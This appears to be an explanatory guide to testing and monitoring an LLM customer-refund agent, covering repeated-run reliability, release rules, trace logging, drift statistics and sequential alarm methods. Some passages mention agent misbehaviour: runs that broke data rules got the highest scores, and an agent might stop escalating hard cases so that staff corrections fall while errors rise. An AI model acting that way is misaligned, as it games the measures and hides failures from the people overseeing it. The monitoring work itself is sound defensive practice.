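An agent's pass^k is usually higher than pᵏ because tasks differ in difficulty. An agent that always succeeds on nine of ten tasks and always fails the tenth has an average success rate of 90% and a pass^8 of 90%. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) cites an early τ-bench result in which GPT-4o succeeded 61% of the time on a single attempt and 25% of the time on eight in a row, while independent runs would have given 2%. One of the coding agents that Bjarnason and colleagues tested averaged 63.5% and had a pass^5 of 49.1%, while independent runs would have given 10%. Runs can also fail together because of an outage or shared memory.

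Scattered and repeated failures need different remedies. If the refund agent fails at random, a second attempt or a reviewer may catch the error. If it fails every time an account has two kettles, a retry won't help and engineers have to fix the cause. Some current agents fail repeatedly in this way. In one class of tasks in *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), 11 of 13 agents did not get a single task right on all three attempts. Pass^k is an average, so it can stay the same while one kind of request becomes less reliable and another improves. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) therefore also compares repeated runs task by task.

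### Severe failures and the rule of three

Suppose the agent goes through 300 different test conversations in which a customer falsely claims approval, and it never pays. Its failure rate could still be above zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

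For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 300 clean runs, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%, and with 3,000 it is about 0.1%. If 500 customers a month made such claims about $140 kettles, a 1% failure rate would mean five wrong payments a month, or $700.

The bound holds only for the conditions sampled. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), which tests an automated evaluator, found no false results in 20 cases. That puts the upper bound on the rate of false results at 13.9%, below the 20% limit set beforehand, but only for the kinds of cases tested. For the refund agent, 300 claims about a phone call reveal little about how it would handle a forged email. Dishonest customers also don't arrive at random, since they keep trying until some wording works.

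*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) shows that when a harm is rare enough, a fixed-prompt test of any practical size gives little evidence of safety. For such harms, the shop has to rely on controls outside the model, such as the payment service's own check for a recorded approval.

### Related scenarios and many comparisons

The 300 conversations might really be 30 scenarios in ten wordings each. An agent that handles one wording correctly will probably handle the other nine, so the runs are not 300 independent trials. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) makes the same objection to counting repeated attempts at one task as separate trials. The design effect measures the loss:

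DE = 1 + (m − 1) · ICC

Here m is the number of runs per scenario, and ICC, the intracluster correlation, measures how alike the results within a scenario are. With m = 10 and an ICC of 0.5, DE is 5.5. The 300 runs then contain about as much information as 55 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 1% to about 5.5%. If the ten wordings always give the same result, the runs are equivalent to only 30 independent trials, and the bound is about 10%. The ICC can't be estimated from a test without failures, so it is safer to count scenarios instead of runs.

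Clustering affects comparisons of averages too. In one of Kotawala's examples, 432 questions seemed enough to tell two models apart. After Kotawala allowed for the questions being grouped into 14 subjects, the number rose to 13,621, more than the benchmark contains. A simple remedy is to average the runs of each scenario, then compare the versions scenario by scenario.

Running more tests raises the chance of a false alarm. If the shop tests 20 types of request at the 5% level and nothing has changed, it has a 64% chance of at least one alarm, assuming the tests are independent. The Bonferroni correction reduces this risk by dividing the 5% by the number of tests. Kotawala calculates that with 40 tests, the correction requires 2.1 times as many questions.

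Kübler and colleagues propose testing all tasks together. Their pooled test adds up the gains and losses, which works best when a change does a little harm everywhere. Their max-drop test checks whether chance could explain the largest fall, which suits a change that harms one task. For one compressed model, the pooled test gave p = 0.21 and the max-drop test gave p = 0.014. But they tested more than a dozen variants, so the lower value may be a false alarm. The shop could name one pooled comparison as its main result in advance and retest any other suspicious fall on fresh requests.

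### Showing that a version is no worse

A test that finds no difference may be too small to detect one. In *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026), graders accepted 21.4% of one agent's reports and 9.5% of another's, but 70 shared prompts were too few to detect a difference, so the result doesn't show that the two agents are equally good.

A non-inferiority test assumes that the new version is unacceptably worse unless the data show otherwise. The shop sets a margin in advance, which is the largest fall in score it will accept, such as 3 points. The new version passes only if the lower limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval for the new score minus the old one is above −3 points. If the versions are equally good and d is 10%, about 690 shared requests give the new version an 80% chance of passing.

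An equivalence test also rules out an improvement larger than the margin. It suits a switch to a cheaper model that should behave like the old one, but not a release meant to improve the agent. In *AltRA-Test* (2026), which tests language models as annotators, a better model passed the non-inferiority test 98% of the time and the equivalence test 3% of the time.

Using two limits instead of one also requires more data, about 950 requests in the refund example. Singh's published tables do not account for this, so at the sample sizes they list, two truly equal models would pass about 60% of the time, not the stated 80%.

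*Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026) applied an equivalence test with a preset margin of 5 points to 635 automation rules. A system built on GPT-5.3-chat was equivalent to GPT-5.2 within that margin, while the best GPT-4.1 setup would have needed a margin of 12 points. Each model ran only once, so the result doesn't account for variation between runs. The margin has to be set before the team sees the data, because afterward the team can always choose one wide enough to pass. Singh audited 16 equivalence claims and found none with a margin declared in advance.

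### A release rule

In a single average, good refunds can make up for a wrong payment. An average can also reward breaking the rules. In the flight-delay experiment, 10 of 312 runs broke the rules on using data, and those 10 included the seven highest scores. The shop should therefore set a separate limit for each type of severe failure. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposes comparing the upper bound on harm with a declared ceiling and the lower bound on success with a declared floor. If neither comparison is conclusive, the team names the evidence it still needs.

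For the refund agent, with d = 10%, the rule could be:

| Measure | Test | Condition for release |
|---|---|---|
| Payments against policy | 473 different conversations with false claims or repeated requests | At most one failure, for an upper bound of 1% |
| Showing a customer someone else's order | 600 different conversations | No failures, for an upper bound of 0.5% |
| Success on ordinary requests | 690 recent requests, both versions | Lower limit of the difference above −3 points |
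| Success on disputed refunds | 250 disputes, both versions | Lower limit of the difference above −5 points |

The first condition allows one failure in 473 conversations because a stricter rule, allowing none in 300, would often block a good agent. Passing under either rule puts the upper bound on the failure rate at 1%. But an agent that pays wrongly once in 1,000 such conversations has a 26% chance of failing under the stricter rule and only an 8% chance under the other. The shop has to choose one before testing, since adding runs after a failure would weaken the guarantee.

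A new version has to meet all four conditions, so the severe limits need no correction for multiple tests. However, this requirement makes good versions more likely to fail. One that meets each condition 90% of the time would meet all four only 66% of the time if the results were independent. When a result is inconclusive, the shop can plan a larger test with fresh requests or let the new version handle only small refunds. Even if a single wrong payment is within the limit, engineers should rerun that conversation 20 times before the release, because dishonest customers can repeatedly exploit a failure that recurs every time.

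## What to record in production and which measures to follow

Once a new version of the refund agent is live, the shop often can't tell whether a refund was right until later, and then only if it stored enough data when the refund was made.

### What a trace should hold

A good trace lets an engineer reconstruct a conversation months later, after several parts of the system have changed.

| Part of the trace | On the refund agent | What it helps to find out |
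|---|---|---|
| Versions | Model, system prompt, harness, settings, tool definitions, policy documents, memory | Which system handled this customer |
| Steps | Every model call and tool call in order, with arguments, results, errors, retries and times | Where the conversation went wrong |
| Blocked actions | A $140 refund that the payment service rejected | What the agent tried to do |
| Outcome | The payment records afterwards, next to the agent's last message | Whether the customer got what the agent promised |
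| Cost | Tokens, seconds and money | Whether the agent has started to work in circles |
| Later events | A staff correction, a complaint, an inspection of the returned kettle | Whether the decision was right |

*LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) also recommends logging the version of the search index and who approved each change to the prompt or settings. The shop can store each prompt or tool definition once and put only a short fingerprint of it in every trace.

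*BekchiAI* (2026) describes a platform that records denied actions as separate events and compares the tools an agent planned to use with those it called. Differences are often harmless, because the agent learns things as it works, but an unplanned call to `process_refund` is still worth checking.

Later events can be matched to the right trace only if both carry the same order or conversation number. Staff should give a reason for each correction, since a clerk may refund a kettle on day 31 as a goodwill gesture even though the agent made no mistake. Corrections cover only the conversations that staff see, so if the agent stops escalating difficult cases, corrections may fall while errors rise.

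### OpenTelemetry's conventions for agents

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines common formats for recording what software does. Its basic unit is the span, a timed record of one operation, which can contain other spans. In OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call*, an agent run appears as an `invoke_agent` span that contains a `chat` span for each model call and an `execute_tool` span for each tool call. The simple kettle refund would produce 12 spans: one for the whole run, six for model calls and five for tool calls.

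OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines fields for the agent's version, the conversation ID, token counts and errors. Separate fields hold the model the harness requested and the model that replied. Judge scores can go into the same trace. Honeycomb, which sells monitoring software, advises attaching each score to the step it evaluates. The shop would add its own fields for the policy version, memory, payment outcome and staff corrections.

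By default, the conventions leave out messages, tool arguments and tool results, because these may be large or sensitive. A default trace of a wrong refund would show that the agent called `process_refund` and how long the call took, but not the amount. Tool definitions are also optional, so a team that wants to detect interface drift has to turn on recording for them or save them elsewhere.

The format is still changing. OpenTelemetry moved its GenAI conventions to their own repository in June 2026, and they still had no official release on August 21 (Wang, 2026, *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*). Earlier changes included replacing the field `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name` (Greptime, 2026). A chart that filters on the old name would suddenly drop to zero, and someone could mistake this for drift. Each trace should therefore record which version of the conventions it follows.

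### Storage, sampling and privacy

Full logs can take up far more space than the conversations themselves, because the harness sends the model the whole history again at every call. If each call adds an amount of text u and the log keeps the full input every time, n calls take up

u · n(n + 1) / 2

If each model call adds messages of size u and the log stores the full conversation at every call, a simple refund with six calls takes up 21u instead of 6u, and a task with 50 calls takes up 1,275u instead of 50u. Storing each message once, and listing which messages the model received in each call, avoids this repetition.

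A shop with 10,000 requests a month can probably keep every trace. In *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) argue that keeping every trace becomes impractical for an organisation such as a bank that logs every step of many agents. They recommend recording less detail and monitoring high-risk agents more heavily than low-risk ones, such as an agent that summarises meetings.

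It is better to keep every trace with a large payment, a tool error, an escalation or a correction, plus a random share of the rest, because a plain random sample misses most rare failures. The system can make this selection only after the run has ended. The fields that OpenTelemetry recommends providing at the start of a span for sampling decisions, such as the provider and the requested model, do not show the outcome.

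Storing some kinds of traces more often than others also distorts the figures. If the shop keeps all 1,000 escalated conversations and a tenth of the other 9,000, escalations make up 53% of the stored traces but only 10% of requests. To get the right rate, the shop has to count each stored trace that wasn't escalated ten times.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* recommends that production systems with large or sensitive records store the text separately and put a reference to it in the trace. An engineer studying response times then can't see customers' addresses. Rao and colleagues note that the times and details of an agent's activity can identify a person even after names are removed. Deleting the text early protects customers but leaves the shop nothing to examine when a bank dispute arrives two months later. It could keep the text until the dispute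 period ends and only the figures after that.

### Measures from confirmed harm to changed inputs

The closer a measure is to actual harm, the more relevant it is and, usually, the later it arrives.

| Measure | Example | Typical delay | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed outcome | An inspection finds nothing wrong with a refunded kettle | Days to months | Covers only some cases |
| Check of the final state | The payment records show $140 paid without an approval | Minutes | Covers only rules that code can express |
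| Judge score | A judge finds that a reply misstated the policy | Minutes to hours | The judge makes mistakes and can itself drift |
| Behavioural measure | The agent escalates half as often, or calls `get_order` three times per request | Minutes | The change may be harmless |
| Input measure | More customers write about burns | Immediate | The agent may handle the new requests well |

Customer satisfaction is hard to place in this order because an agent that paid every claim would get excellent ratings. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* therefore suggests an alert for when high satisfaction coincides with more bypassed safety filters or leaks of personal data.

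A team needs several of these measures because they miss different failures. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026), a judge detected every case of goal drift but only 18% of cases with corrupted context. A monitor that tracked measures such as response time, retries and tool success detected every case of corrupted context but was worse at detecting goal drift.

The shop can run code checks on every conversation because they take little computing power. A judge takes more, so the shop can use it only on risky conversations and a random sample. Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic used a similar design to reduce the computing overhead of a safety filter from 23% to about 1%. A light check covers all traffic, and a heavier one covers only what the light check flags.

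There is little evidence about which measures work best in production. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 sources, 78 of which presented a monitoring approach or tool. Forty-five of the 78 contained no formal evaluation, 24 reported offline or controlled tests, and only nine evaluated monitoring in production.

### When the true outcome arrives late

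Suppose the shop needs 30 days to learn whether a decision was right. If wrong decisions rise from 2% to 6% today, the agent will make about 400 extra mistakes for every 10,000 requests it handles before the first confirmed outcomes arrive. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) calls this interval the blind period. During it, a team has to rely on proxies, faster measures that stand in for the outcome.

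Solozobov tested proxies on about 590,000 card transactions, adding drift artificially and hiding the fraud labels for 30 to 180 days. A combination of proxies always detected drift when the inputs changed, whether or not the meaning of fraud changed too, but never when only the meaning changed. No method could detect such a change from data that look the same before and after it. Estimating accuracy from a model's own confidence doesn't solve the problem either, as Solozobov notes that such estimates tend to be too high under concept drift.

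The refund agent has this problem if it keeps applying the 30-day window after the shop has cut it to 14 days. Unlike a fraud team, the shop knows its own rule, so code that compares each payment with the current policy would find the error within minutes. Somebody has to update that code separately from the documents the agent reads, or both will contain the old rule.

Recent figures can also look too good because some outcomes haven't happened yet. Suppose 4% of last month's refusals have led to complaints, compared with 2% of last week's. If only 1% of last month's refusals had led to complaints after one week, the one-week complaint rate has doubled. The shop should compare groups of requests after the same amount of time.

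Staff can shorten the time an agent runs without a known error rate by reviewing a random sample of its conversations. Reviewing 50 a day gives 350 a week, enough to measure a 5% error rate to within about 2.3 percentage points. Staff can also use these reviews to check how well each proxy tracks this agent's real errors.

### How far a distribution has moved

Many behavioural and input measures are distributions, such as the shares of requests that the agent approves, refuses and escalates. The population stability index (PSI) reduces the difference between two distributions to one number. With pᵢ as the baseline share of category i and qᵢ as its current share,

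PSI = Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ) · ln(qᵢ / pᵢ)

| Decision | Baseline | This week | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | 60% | 80% | 0.20 · ln(0.80 / 0.60) = 0.058 |
| Refuse | 30% | 10% | −0.20 · ln(0.10 / 0.30) = 0.220 |
| Escalate | 10% | 10% | 0 |

The total is about 0.28. A total above 0.2 is a significant shift by a common rule of thumb in finance, though Solozobov points out that this threshold has no theoretical basis or known error rate.

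The index does not show whether the change is bad. A faulty batch of kettles could have led to more valid claims, engineers could have fixed an agent that refused too many honest customers, or the agent could have started accepting false claims of approval. The index would be 0.28 in all three cases. It would also be 0.28 if the shares moved back from 80/10/10 to 60/30/10, because swapping p and q does not change the result.

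A PSI of zero doesn't show that the agent's decisions are correct, either. Suppose out of every 100 requests, the agent approves 20 that it should refuse and refuses 20 that it should approve. The shares stay at 60/30/10 even though 40% of decisions are wrong. To interpret any PSI value, the shop has to check decisions against policy or replay the same requests with the old version.

Small samples raise the population stability index (PSI) by chance. With k categories and samples of n and m requests, an unchanged system has an average PSI of roughly (k − 1)(1/n + 1/m). For ten categories and 100 requests in each period, that is 0.18, almost at the usual threshold. The PSI is also undefined when a category is empty in one period.

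For numbers such as prices or days since delivery, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test avoids dividing the data into categories. It finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

D = max |F₁(x) − F₂(x)|

F₁(x) and F₂(x) are the shares of values up to x in the two periods. If the share of requests made within 14 days of delivery falls from 90% to 60%, D is at least 0.30. The test then calculates whether chance could explain the gap. With 10,000 requests in each period, even a gap of 0.02 is statistically significant at the 5% level, though it may not matter in practice.

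Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each distribution with their average, mᵢ = (pᵢ + qᵢ) / 2:

JSD = ½ Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ / mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ / mᵢ)

Jensen-Shannon divergence runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap, and it can be calculated even when some categories are empty. For the change from 60/30/10 to 80/10/10 it is about 0.05, so a threshold chosen for PSI would not work here. Some software returns the square root instead, which is 0.22 for this change.

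### The Agent Stability Index

Rath (2026), in *Agent Drift*, goes further and combines 12 measures of an agent system into a single score.

| Group | Weight | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Response consistency | 0.30 | Similarity of answers, similarity of reasoning, match between confidence and accuracy |
| Tool use | 0.25 | Choice of tools, their order, their arguments |
| Coordination between agents | 0.25 | Agreement, messages per handover, keeping to roles |
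| Behavioural boundaries | 0.20 | Length of answers, new kinds of error, human interventions |

Each measure runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means perfect stability. The index is a weighted sum of the group averages, with three measures in each group. Rath's rule flags drift when the index stays below 0.75 for three consecutive windows of 50 interactions.

All the evidence comes from 847 workflows that Rath simulated, including the labels for correct answers. Task success was 87.3% for stable systems and 50.6% for drifted ones, but that gap reflects the simulation's assumptions and doesn't show how often real agents drift. Drifted systems also needed about three times as many human interventions, but this comparison is partly circular because the index itself counts interventions. No experiment in the paper tests the index's weights.

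A composite index can hide a serious failure. If all three tool measures fell to 0 while everything else stayed perfect, the index would be exactly 0.75, which is not below the threshold. The refund agent could call the wrong tools in the wrong order with the wrong amounts without triggering an alarm. The score could also drop for an improved agent that reads the policy first and writes shorter replies. The coordination group, a quarter of the total, doesn't apply to an agent that works alone.

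The separate parts of the index are more useful than the total. For example, a chart of the amounts passed to `process_refund` would show a change that the total dilutes, and an engineer would know where to start looking.

### Nautilus Compass

*Nautilus Compass* (Wang, 2026) describes a much narrower tool, which compares each message a user sends to a coding agent with 60 short reference texts. Twenty-five describe good habits, such as checking that a website works after an update, and 35 describe mistakes, such as writing a secret key into a file. The score is the average similarity to the three closest good texts minus the average similarity to the three closest bad ones. If the score is low enough, the tool adds a warning to what the agent reads.

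Wang measures accuracy as the chance that the tool ranks a good message above a bad one, so guessing would score 0.5. The wording of the reference texts mattered most, and rewriting them from general maxims into first-person descriptions of tasks raised accuracy from 0.51 to 0.79. It reached 0.92 only after Wang added reference texts based on the tool's errors on the same 100 test messages. The abstract gives 0.83 for separate messages from real sessions, labelled by a language model, but Wang writes elsewhere in the paper that results on that set will follow.

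The warnings barely changed what agents did. Across six models and 20 prompts each, the average behaviour score rose from 0.83 to 0.84, a difference well within what chance could produce. Of four kinds of behaviour, only resistance to invented history improved significantly, and that improvement would not be significant after correcting for four tests.

Compass scores only what users write, unlike Rath's index, which tracks what agents do. A message about a leaking $64 kettle would get the same score whether the refund agent then paid $64 or $640. Compass is therefore an input measure, although it is described as a drift detector. A similar tool could help the shop find risky requests to store and review, such as claims that staff have approved a refund. Wang estimates that text added by the harness caused about 80% of the false alerts in his own sessions, so the tool would need to separate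 that text from customers' words.

### Results by task type, tool and customer group

Because an overall average can hide a serious failure in a small group, the shop should break down its main measures in several ways:

- By task type, such as simple refunds, disputes and injuries. This also keeps a change in the mix of requests from looking like a change in the agent.
- By tool, with error rates, retries, arguments and empty results for each. If `fetch_policy` returns nothing more often after a rebuild of the search index, the overall success rate may take days to show it.
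- By customer group, such as language, new or returning customers, and chat or email.
- By version of each part, so that a change in any group can be matched with a release.

The shop should examine a difference between customer groups before blaming the agent. If the agent more often refuses customers who write in Spanish, those customers may have made their requests longer after delivery. The shop can check this by comparing requests with the same product, price and time since delivery. To group customers, it should use information it already has, such as the language of the message, instead of having a model guess their age or origin. Participants in the NIST workshops wanted to know who uses a system, because the stakes differ for children and doctors, but saw no easy way to find out without collecting identifying information.

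Small groups give weak evidence, so the shop can pool several weeks of their data and have staff read more of their conversations. Tracking more groups also produces more false alarms, which the alarm rules have to allow for.

### What practitioners say is missing

Rao and colleagues held three workshops and reviewed 87 papers for the NIST report, published in March 2026. They sort monitoring into six categories: whether the system works as intended, whether its infrastructure runs reliably, how people interact with it, security, compliance, and large-scale effects on society. Most of the measures for the refund agent belong to the first category.

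Participants described logs scattered across separate systems, a lack of standards, and costs that lead some organisations to avoid monitoring. They were also unsure what to do when a monitor reports an anomaly. User surveys are of limited help because mainly unhappy people answer them. The report collects opinions and does not measure how common each problem is, but other work describes similar problems. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) says that few organisations can reliably assess the quality of outputs in production beyond error rates and response times. Naveed and colleagues found no source that covered an entire production system.

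The refund shop has a small version of the scattered-log problem, because the model supplier, the payment company and the shop each hold part of the record. Engineers can join the parts later if every call carries the same conversation ID, where the outside services accept one.

### Logging and monitoring under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires some of this recording and monitoring for high-risk systems, such as those that assess creditworthiness or screen job applicants. An agent that handles retail refunds is probably not high-risk. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Under Articles 19 and 26, the provider and the organisation using the system must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws set a different period. Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse performance data for as long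 as the system is in use, a duty called post-market monitoring. Article 73 requires them to report serious incidents to the authorities.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed most of the duties for high-risk AI, including logging. It entered into force on July 27, 2026. The duties now start on December 2, 2027 for uses listed in the AI Act, such as credit scoring and hiring, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as toys.

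The starting date for post-market monitoring is less clear. The law firm Cobalt says the high-risk duties in general have been postponed to 2027 and 2028. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation, lists Articles 72 and 73 as applicable since August 2, 2026 to providers of high-risk AI in some regulated products. These articles are in a different chapter from the logging requirements, so the postponement may not cover them. A provider that waits until 2028 to start monitoring such a product takes a legal risk.

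## Raising alarms and checking the automated judge

Suppose the shop checks 100 of the refund agent's conversations every day, and about 5% failed during the baseline period. It needs a rule for when to alert an engineer about a rise in failures. If engineers get an alert after every bad day, they will soon ignore the alerts, but if the alerts come too late, customers will get wrong refunds for weeks.

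### Why repeated tests raise false alarms

The obvious rule is to run an ordinary significance test every morning and raise an alarm when the result is significant at the 5% level. If nothing has changed, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 independent daily tests is

1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 79%

Testing a rolling window, such as the last seven days, slows the rise in the chance of at least one false alarm, because neighbouring windows share most of their data and false alarms come in clusters. But the chance keeps rising for as long as monitoring continues. The Bonferroni correction doesn't solve the problem either, because it needs a fixed number of tests and ongoing monitoring doesn't have one.

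The false-alarm rate of a rule is how often it raises an alarm when nothing has changed, and its detection delay is how long it takes to raise one after a change. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, define both through N, the time of the alarm. The average run length is the expected value of N when no change ever comes, and the false-alarm rate is 1 divided by it. For a change at time ν, the delay is

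E[N − ν | N > ν]

The daily test at 5% has an average run length of 20 days. Some rules give a stricter guarantee by limiting the chance of ever raising a false alarm. For any rule, a higher threshold means fewer false alarms but a longer delay.

### CUSUM and Page–Hinkley

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, comes from Page's 1954 work. It adds up small excesses, so several slightly bad days count together. If the shop expects 5 failures a day and wants to detect a rise to 10, it would do the following each day:

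1. Subtract the baseline of 5 from the day's failures.
2. Subtract an allowance, usually half of the rise that matters, which here is 2.5.
3. Add the result to the previous day's sum.
4. If the sum is below zero, set it to zero.
5. Raise an alarm if the sum exceeds a threshold h.

As a formula, with xₜ for the failures on day t:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − 5 − 2.5)

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
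|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 4 | 6 | 9 | 8 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Sum | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 5.0 | 6.5 |

With h = 5, the alarm comes on day 7. A daily test would have missed this rise, because even an agent with a 5% failure rate has nine or more failures in 100 conversations on 6.3% of days. Without step 4, a good month would build up a large negative sum that later failures would first have to cancel.

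The shop can choose h by running the chart on recorded or simulated healthy days and adjusting h until false alarms are rare enough. This works only if future healthy days resemble the ones used. Shin and colleagues note that a version of CUSUM that uses probability ratios has the shortest possible worst-case detection delay for its average run length, but only when the distributions before and after the change are both known. The shop rarely knows the distribution after the change, since it depends on how bad the failure is.

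Page–Hinkley is a variant that needs no baseline, because it compares each value with the average x̄ₜ of all values so far:

mₜ = mₜ₋₁ + (xₜ − x̄ₜ − δ)

Here δ is the allowance. The method keeps the lowest value m has reached and raises an alarm when the current m exceeds it by more than a threshold λ. The method is convenient for a measure that has no set target, such as tokens per conversation. But bad days also raise the average. On the seven days above, the average reaches 7.7, and with an allowance of 2.5 the method would hardly react. It needs a long healthy period first, and it can miss a slow decline.

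### Betting that something has worsened

E-processes, the running measures of evidence that limit false alarms in adaptive search, work like a gambler's money. The gambler starts with $1 and bets against the claim that nothing has worsened, meaning that the failure rate is still at most 5%. To detect a rise to 10%, the gambler's money changes after each task by the probability of the result at a 10% failure rate, divided by its probability at 5%:

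- After a failure, multiply by 0.10 / 0.05 = 2.
- After a success, multiply by 0.90 / 0.95 ≈ 0.947.
- Raise an alarm if the money reaches $20.

If the true failure rate is 5%, the average multiplier is 0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × 0.947 ≈ 1, so the gambler can't expect to gain, and at lower failure rates the gambler expects to lose. By Ville's inequality, someone playing such a game has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever turning $1 into $20. An alarm set at 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever being false, even if the shop checks after every task for years. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule that a threshold of 1/α keeps the chance of a false alarm to at most α.

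If the failure rate really is 10%, the logarithm of the money grows on average by

0.10 · ln 2 + 0.90 · ln 0.947 ≈ 0.0207

per task. Reaching 20 then takes about ln 20 / 0.0207, or 145 tasks. This is a typical figure, and a run of luck in either direction can change it a lot. Five failures in a row at the start would be enough for an alarm, because 2⁵ = 32.

The bet suits a rise to 10% better than other rises. At a failure rate of 20% it raises the alarm after only about 31 tasks, but at 7% the money shrinks on average, and the alarm may never come. A bet designed for 7% would need about 800 tasks. Since the shop doesn't know the size of the next change, it can split the $1 equally between bets on 7%, 10% and 20% and watch the total. If the rate rises to 10%, the split delays the alarm by at most about 53 tasks. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022), a review of such methods, describes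 similar mixtures for changes of unknown size.

Betting also makes it practical to watch many groups. If the shop runs separate bets for 20 types of request, it has to raise the threshold from 20 to 400 to keep the total false-alarm chance at 5%. Because the money grows exponentially, the higher threshold only doubles the delay, from 145 to 290 tasks of the affected type.

The tasks don't have to be independent, but each task's chance of failure, given everything that happened before it, has to stay at or below 5%. Xie argues that for language models, the change worth detecting is often a change in how the model behaves given what came before. During a ten-minute payment outage, one failure makes the next very likely, so the bet may reach 20 even though the agent hasn't changed. The alarm is correct in that customers are getting worse service, but the outage may be over before anyone looks.

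### Alarms within a single run

The same approach can stop a single agent run that is going wrong. Sadhuka and colleagues use a verifier, a model that scores each step, and estimate how much more likely the scores so far are in failed runs than in successful ones. They raise an alarm when this ratio passes a threshold. On one dataset, ending doubtful runs early kept up to 90% of the agent's accuracy while using 80% of the tokens. Because the ratio is an estimate, they also offer a way to set the threshold from recorded successful runs. Limiting false alarms to 5% with 95% confidence requires at least 59 such runs.

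A simpler rule may be enough here. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) sets one fixed threshold on the verifier's raw score. On maths problems, this flagged wrong solutions after about half the steps. The e-process monitors caught more wrong solutions, but much later. The quality of the score mattered more than the choice of rule. At a 30% false-alarm rate, the monitors caught over 90% of one model's wrong solutions with a dedicated verifier, and about 50% with the model's own confidence in its words.

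For the refund agent, an alarm is useful only if it comes before `process_refund` runs, so early detection matters a lot. Neither study examined drift. A monitor that checks each run separately can stop a bad refund without showing that bad refunds have become more common.

### Detection after a long healthy period

The gambler loses money while the agent is healthy. At a failure rate of exactly 5%, $1 shrinks to about $0.00000006 over 1,000 tasks. If the rate then rises to 10%, the gambler first has to win back the losses, so the alarm takes about 950 tasks to go off instead of 145. After 10,000 healthy tasks, it takes about 8,200 tasks, which is most of a month for a shop with 10,000 requests a month.

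One remedy is to start again with $1 every week or month. Each restart brings another 5% chance of a false alarm, so after twelve restarts the total chance could reach 46%, unless the shop raises the threshold. If a change happens shortly before a restart, the restart also discards the evidence gathered so far.

E-detectors, which Shin and colleagues introduced, restart at every task. A new gambler arrives with $1 each time, and the detector adds up everyone's money. The shop doesn't need to track them separately. With L for the multiplier of the latest task (2 or 0.947), the total is

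Mₙ = Lₙ · (Mₙ₋₁ + 1)

This is called the Shiryaev–Roberts form. The CUSUM form follows only the richest gambler:

Mₙ = Lₙ · max(Mₙ₋₁, 1)

Some gambler always arrives just as the change happens, so earlier losses don't matter. With the same threshold, the first form never detects a change later than the second. Shin and colleagues recommend the first form when healthy behaviour varies over time.

The guarantee is weaker, however, because a threshold of 20 now ensures only that false alarms come at least 20 tasks apart on average. For a shop with 10,000 requests a month, that would be several a day. To have at most one false alarm a year on average, the shop needs a threshold of 120,000. A third option keeps the strict guarantee by giving later gamblers smaller stakes, so that all the stakes add up to no more than $1. For example, the gambler who starts at task j could get $1/(j(j + 1)). The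 detection delay then grows slowly with the length of the healthy period.

| | Threshold | Guarantee | Delay if the rate is 10% from the start | After 1,000 healthy tasks | After 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One bet | 20 | At most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm | 145 | 950 | 8,200 |
| New bets with shrinking stakes | 20 | At most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm | 180 | 810 | 1,040 |
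| New $1 bet at every task | 120,000 | At least 120,000 tasks between false alarms on average | 570 | 570 | 570 |

These delays are approximate because they come from average growth. For the refund agent, the last row is the best choice. The shop can tolerate one false alarm a year, and a delay of 570 tasks is less than two days if it checks every request, or almost six days if it checks only 100 a day.

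### Separating harmful shifts from harmless ones

The bets above respond only to harm because they use failures, while monitors that track inputs also react to harmless changes. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) tests a model for tabular data under several shifts and calls a shift harmful only if accuracy falls by more than chance could explain (about 4.8 points with 1,280 cases). In one income dataset, the inputs shifted substantially but accuracy rose.

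Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, build on a method by Podkopaev and Ramdas that defines harm directly. Let R₀ be the baseline error rate, R̄ₜ the average error rate since monitoring began, and ε the rise that the team will tolerate. A shift is harmful if

R̄ₜ > R₀ + ε

Neither rate is known exactly, so the monitor raises an alarm only when a lower bound on R̄ₜ exceeds an upper bound on R₀ by more than ε. The lower bound holds at all times simultaneously, so checking it constantly does not invalidate it.

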